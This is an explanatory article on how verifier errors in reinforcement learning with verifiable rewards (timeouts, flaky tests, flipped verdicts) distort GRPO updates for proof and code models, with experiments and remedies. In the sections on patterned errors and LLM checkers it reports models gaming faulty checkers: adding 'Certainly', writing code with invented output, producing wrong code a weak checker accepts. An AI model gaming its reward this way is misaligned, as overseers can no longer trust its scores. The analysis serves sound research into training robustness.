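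The combined update can then point in the wrong direction, because all prompts share one set of parameters. Suppose one parameter controls how readily the model splits a proof into many cases. Training on one theorem lowers it by 1, since a short proof works better there, and training on another, which needs the cases, raises it by 1.5. With perfect verdicts, the parameter rises by 0.5. If the checker rejects 60% of correct proofs of the second theorem because they are slow, that theorem raises the parameter by only 0.6. Both contributions still have the right sign, but the parameter falls by 0.4.

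GRPO reweights prompts even when the error rates are the same everywhere, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues show that errors multiply its expected gradient for a prompt by

(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) × σ/σ̃,

where σ is the standard deviation of the correct rewards and σ̃ that of the observed ones. The formula uses the true standard deviations, which a large group estimates well. For a false rejection rate of 2% and no false acceptances, it gives these values:

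| Share of the model's answers that are correct | Size of the gradient compared with perfect verdicts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.91 |
| 99% | 0.57 |

The same 2% error rate hardly matters for a problem of medium difficulty but removes almost half of the signal from one that the model solves almost every time. With perfect verdicts, the rewards for such a problem are almost all 1, so their standard deviation is small, and GRPO enlarges the few remaining differences when it divides by the standard deviation. False rejections raise the standard deviation, so GRPO enlarges those differences less.

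Rad and colleagues derive the effect over time in a simplified model where training adjusts the probabilities of a few ways to solve one problem. With perfect verdicts, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of training steps, but with any constant rate of false rejections it falls only in proportion to 1/t. Solving their equation for a 2% rate shows that cutting wrong answers from 50% to 10% takes only about 5% longer than with perfect verdicts, but cutting them from 10% to 0.1% takes about 2.7 times as long.

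A small false rejection rate should therefore be hard to notice early in training but do serious harm near the end. Their analysis treats each prompt separately, but in practice a model also improves on one problem by training on others.

### Error rates that differ between answers

In both cases above, the checker treats all correct answers to a prompt alike. A time limit is more likely to reject slow correct answers than fast ones, so verdict errors begin to train the model to favor faster ones.

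Suppose the model knows two correct proofs of a theorem and writes each of them half the time. Lean checks proof A in two seconds and always accepts it. Proof B takes 40 seconds and passes 70% of the time, because the server is sometimes overloaded. The model chooses between them through two numbers called *logits*, and a higher logit makes a proof more likely. The gradient for a proof's logit is

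(probability of the proof) × (its expected reward − the average expected reward).

If the reward is based on correctness, both proofs receive 1, the average is 1, and both gradients are 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0, so the model doesn't change. With the actual verdicts, the average is 0.85, and the gradient is 0.5 × (1 − 0.85) = 0.075 for proof A's logit and 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.85) = −0.075 for proof B's. Each update moves the model toward A until it rarely writes B, because the expected acceptance is highest when it always writes A.

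The average error rate is not enough to predict this. The checker rejects 15% of the correct proofs, so the formula for constant error rates gives a gradient of 0.85 × 0 = 0. Cai and colleagues identify the missing term as the covariance between the verdict and ∇log π among equally correct answers, which is exactly 0.075 in this example.

The effect can also be distinguished from noise after few samples. If the training loop subtracts the average reward of 0.85, the push from a single sample has a standard deviation of about 0.16, and the average push toward A is twice its standard error after about 20 samples.

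While the model still makes mistakes, the bias is easy to overlook. Suppose it writes A and B a quarter of the time each and a wrong proof the other half. The logit of A then rises by 0.144 and that of B by 0.069, compared with 0.125 each under perfect verdicts. The model learns both correct proofs, but it learns A about twice as fast. The logit of B starts to fall only when the average acceptance rate exceeds B's rate of 70%.

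Early differences like this can grow. In Rad and colleagues' model, even when the verdicts are perfect, the correct approach that starts with the largest share eventually displaces the other correct ones, because it appears in more samples and so receives larger updates. If two approaches start out about equally common, a small difference in how often they pass could plausibly determine which one remains. Rad and colleagues did not test this, because their model applies errors equally to all correct answers.

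Running the checker only on slower machines can strengthen the preference for A. If B then always times out, the push toward A more than triples, from 0.075 to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

When the verifier is a test suite or a speed measurement, the update can also favor a wrong answer. Suppose a correct but slow program finishes within the suite's time limit on 60% of runs, and a fast program with a threading bug passes on 80% because the bug seldom shows. If the model writes each half the time, the update changes the faulty program's logit by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.7) = +0.05 and the correct one's by −0.05. The suite's overall error rates could still be very low if it judges nearly all other programs correctly.

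*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) supports the concern about averages. In a controlled task with error patterns the researchers chose, neither the overall error rate nor Youden's index was a good predictor of delays, stalls or collapses in training.

#### When the preference for cheap answers is welcome

A preference for answers that are quick to check is sometimes desirable. A proof that will join a library gets compiled again by everyone who uses the library, so a two-second proof is better than a 40-second one. Quick proofs also let the training loop check more answers per hour. Kim and Yun proposed that pressure toward quick proofs was one reason their 15-second limit succeeded.

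The preference does harm when the model will later need the method that takes more compute. For example, proof A may use a trick that happens to work for one theorem, while proof B uses an induction that also proves harder ones. As the model uses the induction less often, it produces fewer correct proofs of the harder theorems to learn from.

The penalty for unstable verdicts is also unwelcome when the instability has nothing to do with the answer. A model learns nothing of lasting value by ordering its lemmas to suit one release of Z3, or by avoiding a tactic that was slow because another job filled the server's memory. One way to decide whether a penalty is welcome is to write the preference it teaches as a rule and check whether the team would accept it. Many teams would accept "prefer proofs that need fewer heartbeats", but few would accept "prefer proofs that finish in 60 seconds when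 the cluster is busy".

### One false rejection in a group of eight

If the checker accepts m of K answers, GRPO gives each accepted answer an advantage of √((K − m)/m) and each rejected answer an advantage of −√(m/(K − m)).

With one false rejection among eight correct answers, the rejected answer gets −2.65 and the others +0.38, as in the earlier Z3 example. With perfect verdicts, all eight would get zero. (Some code, including that used for *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, divides by a slightly larger estimate of the standard deviation, which gives −2.47 and +0.35.)

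The false rejection's advantage of −2.65 is as far from zero as the advantage of the only correct answer to a very hard problem. The squares of the eight advantages add up to 8 in every group with mixed verdicts, so GRPO gives a group whose verdicts differ only because of a timeout the same overall weight as a group with four correct and four wrong answers. Without the division by the standard deviation, the false rejection would get −0.875 and the other answers +0.125. The squares would then add up to 0.875, compared with 2 for the group with four correct answers, so the group with the timeout would carry less than half as much weight.

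At a false rejection rate of 2%, the chance that a group of eight correct answers contains at least one false rejection is

1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 15%.

If all eight answers are equally likely to be rejected, each has an expected advantage of zero, and the group adds only noise. But if some take less compute to check than others, GRPO amplifies the difference. Suppose a group has four copies of proof A, which always passes, and four of proof B, which passes 70% of the time. Averaged over the possible verdicts, A gets an advantage of +0.375 and B gets −0.375. Without dividing by the standard deviation, they would get only +0.15 and −0.15. When the model always solves a problem, the only reward differences left come from unstable verdicts, and GRPO gives them as much weight as it would give differences in correctness.

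#### What happens when the trainer discards uniform groups

When all verdicts in a group agree, every advantage is zero, so some training systems discard the group and sample another prompt in its place. This saves computation on the update but changes the make-up of the batch.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 prompts, the model always solves 600, never solves 200, and sometimes solves the other 200, whose groups all contain both correct and incorrect answers. With a 2% false rejection rate, about 90 of the 600 groups of correct answers also have mixed verdicts. These 90 are 9% of all groups but 31% of the roughly 290 that the filter keeps. (This ignores the few mixed groups that false rejections make uniform.) Later in training, when the model always solves 900 of the prompts and sometimes solves 50, false rejections alone give about 134 groups mixed verdicts, or 73% of the groups kept.

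The signal-to-noise ratio of the total gradient doesn't change, because the discarded groups would have added nothing to the gradient. But in the first example, a system that refills its batch to 1,000 mixed groups would include about 310 groups that are mixed only because of verdict errors, instead of 90. Each update then contains more signal and more noise. A team that judges its data by the share of mixed groups could also mistake false rejections for useful difficulty and keep training on problems the model has already mastered.

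#### What happens when the only correct answer fails

On hard problems, false rejections remove signal instead of adding noise. If one of eight proofs is correct and the checker accepts it, that proof gets an advantage of +2.65. If the check times out, all eight rewards and advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from a correct proof that it may not find again for a long time.

Suppose the model finds a correct proof on 5% of attempts. A group of eight attempts then contains at least one correct proof 34% of the time. If the checker falsely rejects 30% of correct proofs, the share of groups with an accepted proof falls to 25%, so the model loses about a quarter of its useful groups. Proofs of hard theorems are probably longer and slower to check than average, which would concentrate timeouts in the groups with the fewest correct proofs. The false-rejection rate on hard theorems may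 be this high even when the average for the whole training set is only 2% or 3%.

A false acceptance on a problem the model can't solve has the opposite effect. The wrong answer becomes the only accepted one in its group and gets an advantage of +2.65. If the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, this happens in nearly 8% of groups with no correct answer. A sound proof checker avoids this problem, but flaky tests and verdicts based on a single timing can cause it.

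### Independent and shared errors

So far the errors have affected each answer separately, as when one check runs on a slow machine. Other errors affect the whole group. If the database that the tests need is down, every program fails, and all eight rewards are zero. The group then adds nothing to the reward gradient. If such outages hit a fraction p of groups, the expected advantages are multiplied by 1 − p, which leaves their proportions unchanged.

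*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* analyzes a more extreme case, in which an error turns every accepted answer in the group into a rejected one and the reverse. Each reward r becomes 1 − r. The differences between rewards change sign but not size, so every advantage A becomes −A. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

The expected update keeps its direction as long as p is below 50%. Such flips are rare in practice and would need something like a harness that misreads the checker's exit code, but the formula matters because that study's main experiments use whole-group flips.

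The table compares three kinds of verdict error, each with a probability of 10%, for a group of three correct and five wrong proofs. With perfect verdicts, each correct proof gets an advantage of +1.29.

| Error | Average advantage of a correct proof | Standard deviation | Groups that push a correct proof down |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker rejects all eight proofs | 1.16 | 0.39 | 0% |
| The checker rejects each correct proof independently | 1.19 | 0.61 | 27% |
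| The harness flips all eight verdicts | 1.03 | 0.77 | 10% |

Outages and independent rejections produce almost the same average advantage but affect single updates quite differently. In an outage, the group contributes nothing to the update. With independent rejections, the group still contributes, but in more than a quarter of groups, equally correct proofs receive advantages of opposite sign. At the same error rate, false rejections therefore do less harm when they occur together. The flip isn't directly comparable with outages or independent rejections, because it also causes wrong proofs to be accepted.

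Even when each answer faces the same error rates, the way errors are shared within a group affects the variance of the advantages. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* compares the whole-group flip with a scheme that makes two separate random decisions for the group, one to reject all correct answers and one to accept all wrong ones. If each decision has a probability of 10%, the advantages stay the same in 81% of groups, vanish in 18% and change sign in 1%. The average advantage is 0.8A, the same as when the whole group flips with a probability of 10%, but the variance is half as large.

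Swapping the two error rates also leaves the probabilities in this scheme unchanged. A fault that accepts every answer is as harmless to the gradient as one that rejects every answer, since both make the rewards equal. If a grader mistakenly applies the reference patch to a whole group, the error doesn't reinforce wrong answers, although the reported success rate will be too high.

This holds only if the rewards are exactly equal, and other parts of the reward can make them differ. In that study's training runs, an answer without a code block gets −0.25 regardless of the test results. Suppose the test server is down, seven answers contain code and one doesn't. The rewards are seven zeros and one −0.25. After GRPO divides by the small standard deviation, the answer without code gets −2.65 and the others get +0.38. Because of the outage, this programming problem trains the model only on formatting,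 with advantages as large as in any other group.

A single cause can still affect the proofs in a group differently. If a server slows down for a minute while a whole group is waiting, the two-second proofs still pass but the 40-second proofs time out, so the update favors the fast ones. Sending a whole group to one machine therefore makes complete outages harmless but doesn't remove the bias toward answers that are quick to check.

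### Where clipping and the optimizer change the result

The formulas above give the expected gradient before the model has been updated on its answers. Training systems often make several updates from one batch of answers, and GRPO limits these by *clipping*. For each token, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.28, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.80.

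All ratios equal 1 at the first update, so clipping has no effect and the factor of 1 − 2p for whole-group flips is exact. It fails once a ratio leaves the allowed range. Suppose a token's ratio has reached 1.4 and its true advantage is +1. With correct verdicts, clipping makes the gradient with respect to the ratio zero. If the verdicts are flipped, the advantage is −1, clipping doesn't apply, and the gradient is −1. With p = 10%, the expected gradient is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1, whereas scaling the clean gradient would give (1 − 0.2) × 0 = 0. The errors therefore move the ratio back toward the allowed range, even at p = 50%, where the factor is zero.

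How often this happens depends on the step size. Rad and colleagues show that with small steps, clipping doesn't change the main part of the dynamics, and Cai and colleagues expect clipping to be rarely active in that case. The formulas are less accurate for a system that reuses each batch many times or has a high learning rate.

Clipping gives some protection against a single false rejection. An advantage of −2.65 lowers a token's probability quickly, but stops pushing it down once it has fallen by 20%. This protection lasts for only one batch. The ratios reset to 1 in the next batch, so a proof that repeatedly times out can keep losing probability. Clipping does not distinguish false rejections from newly found correct proofs, so it also limits the effect of a correct proof's +2.65 advantage. Consistent with this, El Mansouri and colleagues found in a test that clipping made updates more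 stable but did not remove the bias from false verdicts.

Most language-model training uses Adam, which divides each parameter's average gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. If verdict errors made every gradient exactly 3% smaller, Adam would cancel the change almost completely. If the errors instead add variance, the typical size goes up while the average doesn't, so Adam takes smaller steps in the useful direction. The factor 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ is therefore a poor predictor of how much slower a real training run will be.

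In the two-proof example, clipping can slow the shift from proof B to proof A, and Adam can change its speed, but neither corrects the shift, because neither uses any information about whether B is correct.

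## How much verdict noise training tolerates in experiments

Several teams have trained models with deliberately corrupted verdicts and compared the results with those from clean training. In some experiments, reversing the verdicts for one group in five barely hurt the model. In others, a much rarer error ruined it. The outcome depends more on which answers the errors affect than on how many there are.

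### Flipped test results on short Python problems

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems. They used 374 problems for training and 90 for validation, each with three tests. The model wrote 16 answers per problem, and an answer's reward was the share of tests it passed, or −0.25 if it contained no code block. During training, the harness flipped some test results, both passes and failures, and drew new flips each time a problem came up. The validation scores used the correct test results.

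The harness flips test results in one of four ways: each result separately, all three results for one answer, one test's results for all 16 answers in the group, or every result in the group. Most runs use whole-group flips, which multiply the expected advantages by 1 − 2p, where p is the flip rate. The table shows the average of two late evaluations, at steps 239 and 259.

| Flip rate | Runs | Late score | Difference from clean training, in points (95% interval) |
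|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.890 | – |
| 5% | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 15% | 4 | 0.885 | −0.5 (−2.7 to +1.7) |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 25% | 4 | 0.876 | −1.4 (−3.5 to +0.8) |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The model scored 0.487 before training, so with 30% of verdicts flipped it still made nearly all the progress it made without flips. At 50%, the average fell below the starting score, but the four runs differed so much that the interval around that average extends beyond the range of possible scores.

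These rates are far higher than those measured for real checkers. The 60-second limit in Milikic and colleagues' experiment falsely rejected about 3% of correct Lean proofs, and only 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified verdicts that Ding and colleagues repeated were unstable. Low error rates alone do not show that the errors are harmless.

### Why the experiment sets no general tolerance

The intervals are wide enough that the results are compatible with a loss of 2.9 points at 20% flips and 4.3 points at 5%, where there are only three runs. The intervals also describe only the variation between training seeds. One point is less than one of the 90 validation problems, and another set of 90 could give a different ranking.

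Some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish answers rather than from learning to write correct code. Early in training, the model often used up its token limit before giving an answer. The flips left the −0.25 penalty for a missing code block unchanged, so training still reliably discouraged unfinished answers. Plesner and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement came from this and how much from better programming.

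How much noise training appears to tolerate also depends on the measure. With 40% of verdicts flipped, the highest share of single answers that passed all three tests was 75.6%, compared with 81.4% in clean training. But the share of problems with at least one passing answer in 16 attempts was 89.4% in both cases. These figures come from two runs per setting.

A small check on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, gave similar results. The best score was 0.600 with clean rewards, 0.604 with 5% flips and 0.603 with 30%, up from 0.540 before training. Each setting had one run, and the training algorithm was a variant of GRPO.

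Plesner and colleagues write that their averages do not establish a general threshold, but a later paper, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites their study as showing that training tolerates up to 15% noise.

### Flips that hit single answers

At the same 10% rate, the kind of flip seems to matter. The table gives scores at the end of training, with the number of runs in brackets. GLM4 9B is a model from another developer.

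| What the harness flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
| Every result in the group | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |
| One test, for all answers | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
| All tests of one answer | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
| Each result separately | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |

One likely reason is that when all 16 answers in a group are correct, flipping the whole group's verdicts or flipping one test for every answer keeps their rewards equal, so their advantages stay at zero. If the harness flips the verdict on each answer independently with 10% probability, the chance that at least one of the 16 gets a wrong reward is 1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%. GRPO then gives that answer a large negative advantage, as in the earlier example of one timeout among eight correct proofs.

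The evidence for this difference is thin. For Qwen3 8B, the gap between whole-group flips and flips of whole answers is 2.0 points, with a standard error of about 1.2 points, so it could be due to chance. The gap for GLM4 9B is in the same direction, but the comparison includes only one run with independent flips. A third model, Llama 3.1 8B, adds little evidence because its score fell from 0.658 to 0.505 late in training even with correct rewards.

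Flaky tests and timeouts usually affect some answers in a group and not others, so experiments that flip the verdicts on single answers are the better comparison. However, most of the reassuring results come from experiments that flip the verdicts on a whole group at once.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. Qwen3 8B finished at 0.869 when trained with a 30-billion-parameter checker. Trained with a 4-billion-parameter checker, it peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the checker kept rising. Both checkers recognized over 90% of the correct answers, but a larger share of the code the smaller one accepted was wrong.

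The decline suggests that the model learned to write code that the smaller checker wrongly accepted. But each checker was used in one run, where it judged the answers of the model being trained. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the checkers' error rates.

### Noise and the speed of learning

Rad and colleagues decided independently for each answer whether to flip its verdict, and used many more problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight answers per problem and no penalty for drifting from a reference model. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 updates per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

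| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model learned when 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ was positive, barely changed when it was zero, and became almost useless when it was negative, an order that matches their theory.

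The row with 70% false rejections best approximates a sound proof checker with a bad time limit. The model still made 40% of the progress it made with correct verdicts. But the false rejections in this experiment were random, whereas a time limit rejects the correct answers that are slow to check.

At the same value of 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections. Their equation for GRPO offers an explanation, because the speed of learning is proportional to (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. If 12.8% of answers are correct and the checker rejects 70% of those, it accepts only 3.8% of all answers, and σ is 0.19. If it instead accepts 70% of wrong answers, it accepts 74% of all answers, and σ is 0.44. Assuming every problem is equally hard, the equation predicts learning about 2.3 times as fast with false rejections as with false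 acceptances. Late in training, false rejections slow learning more, because they keep σ high when nearly all answers are correct.

The experiment is good evidence that noise slows learning, but weaker evidence that it leaves final accuracy unchanged. The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues take no position on what accuracy longer runs would reach.

Losses are larger in other setups. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that randomly flipped verdicts lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model, in experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues. Those runs used a drift penalty, a fixed amount of training and no clipping. Restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. Cai and colleagues also found that random errors lowered scores.

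### Learning from rewards that carry no information

A model's score can rise even when its rewards are unrelated to correctness. Shao and colleagues (2025) gave random rewards to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The theory predicts no systematic improvement from random rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of the gains disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

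Researchers disagree about why random rewards improved the Qwen model. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping strengthens the model's existing habit of reasoning in a style resembling program code. Another group suspects that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group calculates that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the improvement, and reports gains from random rewards in other model families too.

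Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that this kind of training is not robust to noise. They attribute an earlier favorable result mainly to correct labels left in its supposedly noisy dataset. They also object to modeling errors as random flips, because the usual rule-based checkers for mathematics are deterministic.

In one set of experiments, a model's wrong answers replaced the reference answers. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks dropped by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A wrong reference rewards the same wrong answer every time the model gives it, so training never corrects the error.

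Gupta and Joshi argue that much of the dispute comes from comparing different kinds of error, which seems right. Random flips still give a correct answer the higher average reward as long as ρ₀ + ρ₁ is less than 1, but a wrong reference answer rewards an incorrect answer over the correct one on that question. The type of model also matters. Lv and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on MATH-500 when rewards were reversed for 40% of questions, against 75.9% with correct rewards, whereas Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

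To show that its noisy checker is good enough, a team therefore needs a control run with random rewards. It should also use a second model family and test problems published after the models' training data was collected. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so many of the results on noise tolerance could partly reflect properties of that family.

### Errors that follow a pattern

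In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues studied checker mistakes that depend on the text of an answer. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where a program can determine the correct verdict for every answer. They gave the checker specific faults.

One fault rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark. The models learned to avoid the mark, after which learning continued to nearly the same final accuracy. Faults that accepted wrong answers did more harm:

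- When the checker accepted answers that were close to the right number, it accepted nearly every answer after about 50 steps, and the models stopped improving.
- When it accepted anything containing "Certainly", the models added the word but kept doing arithmetic, and accuracy leveled off below that of clean training.
- When it accepted anything containing "python", the models wrote code with invented output. By Gupta and Joshi's figures, accuracy fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% with correct verdicts.

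The "python" error was rare at first because the models seldom used the word, so an audit of the checker before training would have found a very low rate of false acceptance. A trigger that worked only half the time did not come to dominate the models' answers, so training may also favor correct code over a bug that a flaky test catches on half its runs. But on a task where the model almost never finds a correct solution, training could still favor the buggy code, because it passes half the time.

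The formatting fault resembles a time limit because the model can learn to avoid whatever the checker rejects. The model loses nothing by changing a formatting mark, but if a theorem has only slow proofs, it can avoid rejection only by giving up on the theorem.

Real test suites have produced milder results. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP problems with either the original tests (about three per problem) or a separate set (about 100 per problem). Zhang did five runs of 400 steps with each set and fixed the main analyses in advance. The original tests consistently accepted certain wrong programs, which raised the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new problems, the model trained with the larger set scored only 0.20 points higher, with an upper bound of 0.75.

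Zhang audited the programs that only the original tests accepted and confirmed that 47.6% of them were wrong. Many of the others failed the larger test set because of flaws in that set, so the experiment compares two imperfect checkers. The share of false acceptances did not grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. The result is good evidence that weak tests do little harm in short training runs with small models. A stronger model, or one trained for longer, might find more ways to pass the tests with wrong programs.

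Persistent false rejections also reduce the trained model's performance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a rule-based checker for mathematics rejected correct answers because of their form. The trained model scored 51.8, compared with 54.5 when a second checker accepted those answers.

Errors also tend to cluster by prompt. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this for rule-based answer checkers with the intraclass correlation,

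ρ = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W).

Here B measures how much the error rate varies between groups, W measures the variation within groups, and k is the group size. A value of 0 means that errors are independent, and a value of 1 means that each group's verdicts are either all wrong or all right. Gupta and Joshi report a value of 0.53 for groups of eight, and caution that differences in difficulty between prompts may explain part of it.

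The average error rate is misleading when errors are this correlated. If 3% of verdicts are wrong and the correlation is 0.53, then when one answer in a group has a wrong verdict, each other answer in the group has a 0.03 + 0.53 × 0.97 ≈ 54% chance of having one too. It is unknown whether Lean timeouts cluster this strongly, but a team can compute the same correlation from logged verdicts and reference verdicts.

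### What carries over to time limits and flaky tests

Errors are much easier to tolerate when they are redrawn each time a problem comes up. In the MBPP experiment, each update step used 48 of the 374 problems, so each problem came up about 33 times in 260 steps. With 20% whole-group flips, a typical problem had reversed rewards about 7 times and correct rewards about 26 times. A given problem had around a 1 in 18,000 chance of getting reversed rewards more often than correct ones.

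Suppose instead that a fault always affects the same 20% of problems. If it rejects every answer to those 75 problems, their groups contribute nothing and the model in effect trains on the other 299. If it reverses their verdicts, all 33 encounters with each problem push the model toward wrong answers. In all three cases, the corruption affects about 20% of the groups.

Changes in server load average out over repeated checks, but slow proofs remain more likely to time out. None of the flip experiments includes this bias, because the harness flipped verdicts regardless of how long an answer took to check.

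Judging by these experiments, errors that are independent of the answer, such as random worker crashes, would probably lower performance by less than the difference between two training seeds if they occurred at a rate of 1% to 3%. The experiments don't put an upper limit on the damage from timeouts that fall mainly on long proofs, even at an average rate of 3%. Flaky tests could belong to either group. A port conflict that can stop any program is close to random noise, but a race condition that appears only in programs with threads depends on the answer.

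Whole-group flips also reward wrong answers, which Lean timeouts can't do, so in this respect the flips are a harsher test than a time limit.

### The experiment that is missing

Gupta and Joshi tabulate 16 studies of how verifier errors affect training, none of which examines errors caused by machine load or time limits. Kim and Yun trained under several clock limits but did not measure which correct proofs failed because of load.

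A suitable experiment would train the same model on the same Lean problems under four reward rules. The team first records how much slower checks run on its normal cluster over a week. During training, it checks every proof on uncrowded machines with a generous time limit and records the verdict and checking time. It can then calculate the verdict each proof would have received on the busy cluster, without overloading any servers during training. If a proof takes 25 seconds to check and the recorded slowdown is threefold, the check would have taken 75 seconds and failed a 60-second limit.

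| Reward rule | Which correct proofs fail |
|---|---|
| Reference | None |
| Measured load | Those that would exceed 60 seconds at a slowdown drawn from the record |
| Shuffled | The same number in each batch, chosen at random from all correct proofs |
| Fixed load | Those that would exceed 60 seconds at a slowdown drawn once per problem and then kept |

Comparing the shuffled rule with the reference shows the effect of random false rejections. Comparing measured load with the shuffled rule shows the effect of rejecting slow proofs in particular, because both have the same false rejection rate in each batch of proofs. The fixed rule shows whether it matters that a problem always gets the same slowdown. Proofs in one group should usually get similar slowdowns, since checks that run at the same time share the server's load.

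The final evaluation should use reference verdicts and report scores for fast and slow theorems separately. If the model has learned to avoid slow proofs, its overall score might barely change while its score on theorems that need them falls. Another sign of this avoidance would be a drop in the rate of false rejections while the recorded machine load stays the same, because the model would be writing fewer proofs that run close to the time limit.

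The number of runs determines how small an effect the team can detect. The late scores of the four clean runs in the MBPP experiment had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. With that much variation, the team would need about 8 runs per rule for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two rules, and about 31 runs per rule for a 1-point difference. Each MBPP run took about 64 hours on one H100 GPU, so four rules with 8 runs each would take roughly 2,000 GPU-hours. Lean problems could take more or less GPU time, and adding a second model family would double the total.

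A simpler version of the experiment would use flaky tests. A team could take tasks it had excluded because their tests were unstable, repair the tests, and train two models on the same tasks, one with the repaired tests and the other with the originals. It would then use repaired tests to score both models on held-out tasks. Rerunning the original tests several times on stored answers would show which programs had been at risk of inconsistent verdicts, and whether the model trained with those tests had started to write fewer such programs.

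## Choosing between retries, margins, discarded verdicts and corrected rewards

Even with a pinned environment and sensible limits, some verdicts will be wrong. The harness can rerun the check, treat results close to a limit with caution, leave a verdict out of the update, or adjust the reward for a known error rate.

| Remedy | Error it removes | Cost | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | Errors that differ between runs | Extra checks | If any pass counts, more faulty programs get through flaky tests |
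| Margin | Changes of verdict close to a limit | Longer or repeated runs for some outputs | Less feedback on answers near the limit |
| Discarded verdict | Penalties for faults that the answer didn't cause | Lost training data | Answers that never finish may go unpunished |
| Corrected reward | The average effect of a known error rate | Measuring the rate, and more variance | Can increase the bias against slow answers |

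### Retry rules and their arithmetic

A sound proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, so the harness can accept a proof as soon as any run succeeds. If a correct proof fails 10% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance that it fails three times in a row is 0.1³ = 0.1%. Retries don't fix persistent errors, such as rejecting a proof that needs more heartbeats than the limit allows.

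Retries also reduce the preference for quick proofs. In the earlier example of two correct proofs, A always passed and B passed 70% of the time. With up to three runs, B passes 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3% of the time. The update's push toward A falls from 0.075 to about 0.007.

These figures assume that the runs are independent, but a retry a few seconds later may not be. Anthropic observed, without measuring it formally, that its agents' pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the servers that run the model. Load on a checking cluster can vary similarly. If an overload that outlasts all three runs causes half of the 10% failure rate, about 5% of correct proofs still fail. Sending the retry to another machine, or waiting until the load drops, makes the runs more independent.

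Accepting a program that passes at least one of three test-suite runs is dangerous because a faulty program also gets three chances to pass. The table assumes that one run rejects 10% of correct programs and accepts 5% of faulty ones, with the same rates for every program in each class.

| Rule | Correct programs rejected | Faulty programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 10% | 5% |
| Accept if any of three runs passes | 0.1% | 14.3% |
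| Accept if at least two of three pass | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Accept only if all three pass | 27.1% | 0.01% |

The majority rule improves both rates. The harness can stop when the first two runs agree, so with these rates it needs about 2.1 runs per program on average instead of three.

A harness that reruns only the failed tests is using the "any of three" rule, even if nobody intended it. Rerunning failed tests is common in software development, where it saves programmers from investigating spurious failures, but in training it rewards programs that work only some of the time.

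A majority vote can also make verdicts less accurate, because it helps only if a single run is more likely to be right than wrong. The program with a threading bug in an earlier example passed on 80% of runs, so a majority vote over three runs would accept it 90% of the time. Requiring all three runs to pass would lower that to 51%, but would also reject more correct programs. If such bugs are common, a better test for them would help more than any voting rule.

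### Retrying only the checks that hit a limit

Most rejections of Lean proofs don't need a second run. If a step failed, Lean will normally report the same error again, and a proof that exceeded the heartbeat limit will exceed it again. Only rejections caused by a clock timeout or a crashed worker need a second run.

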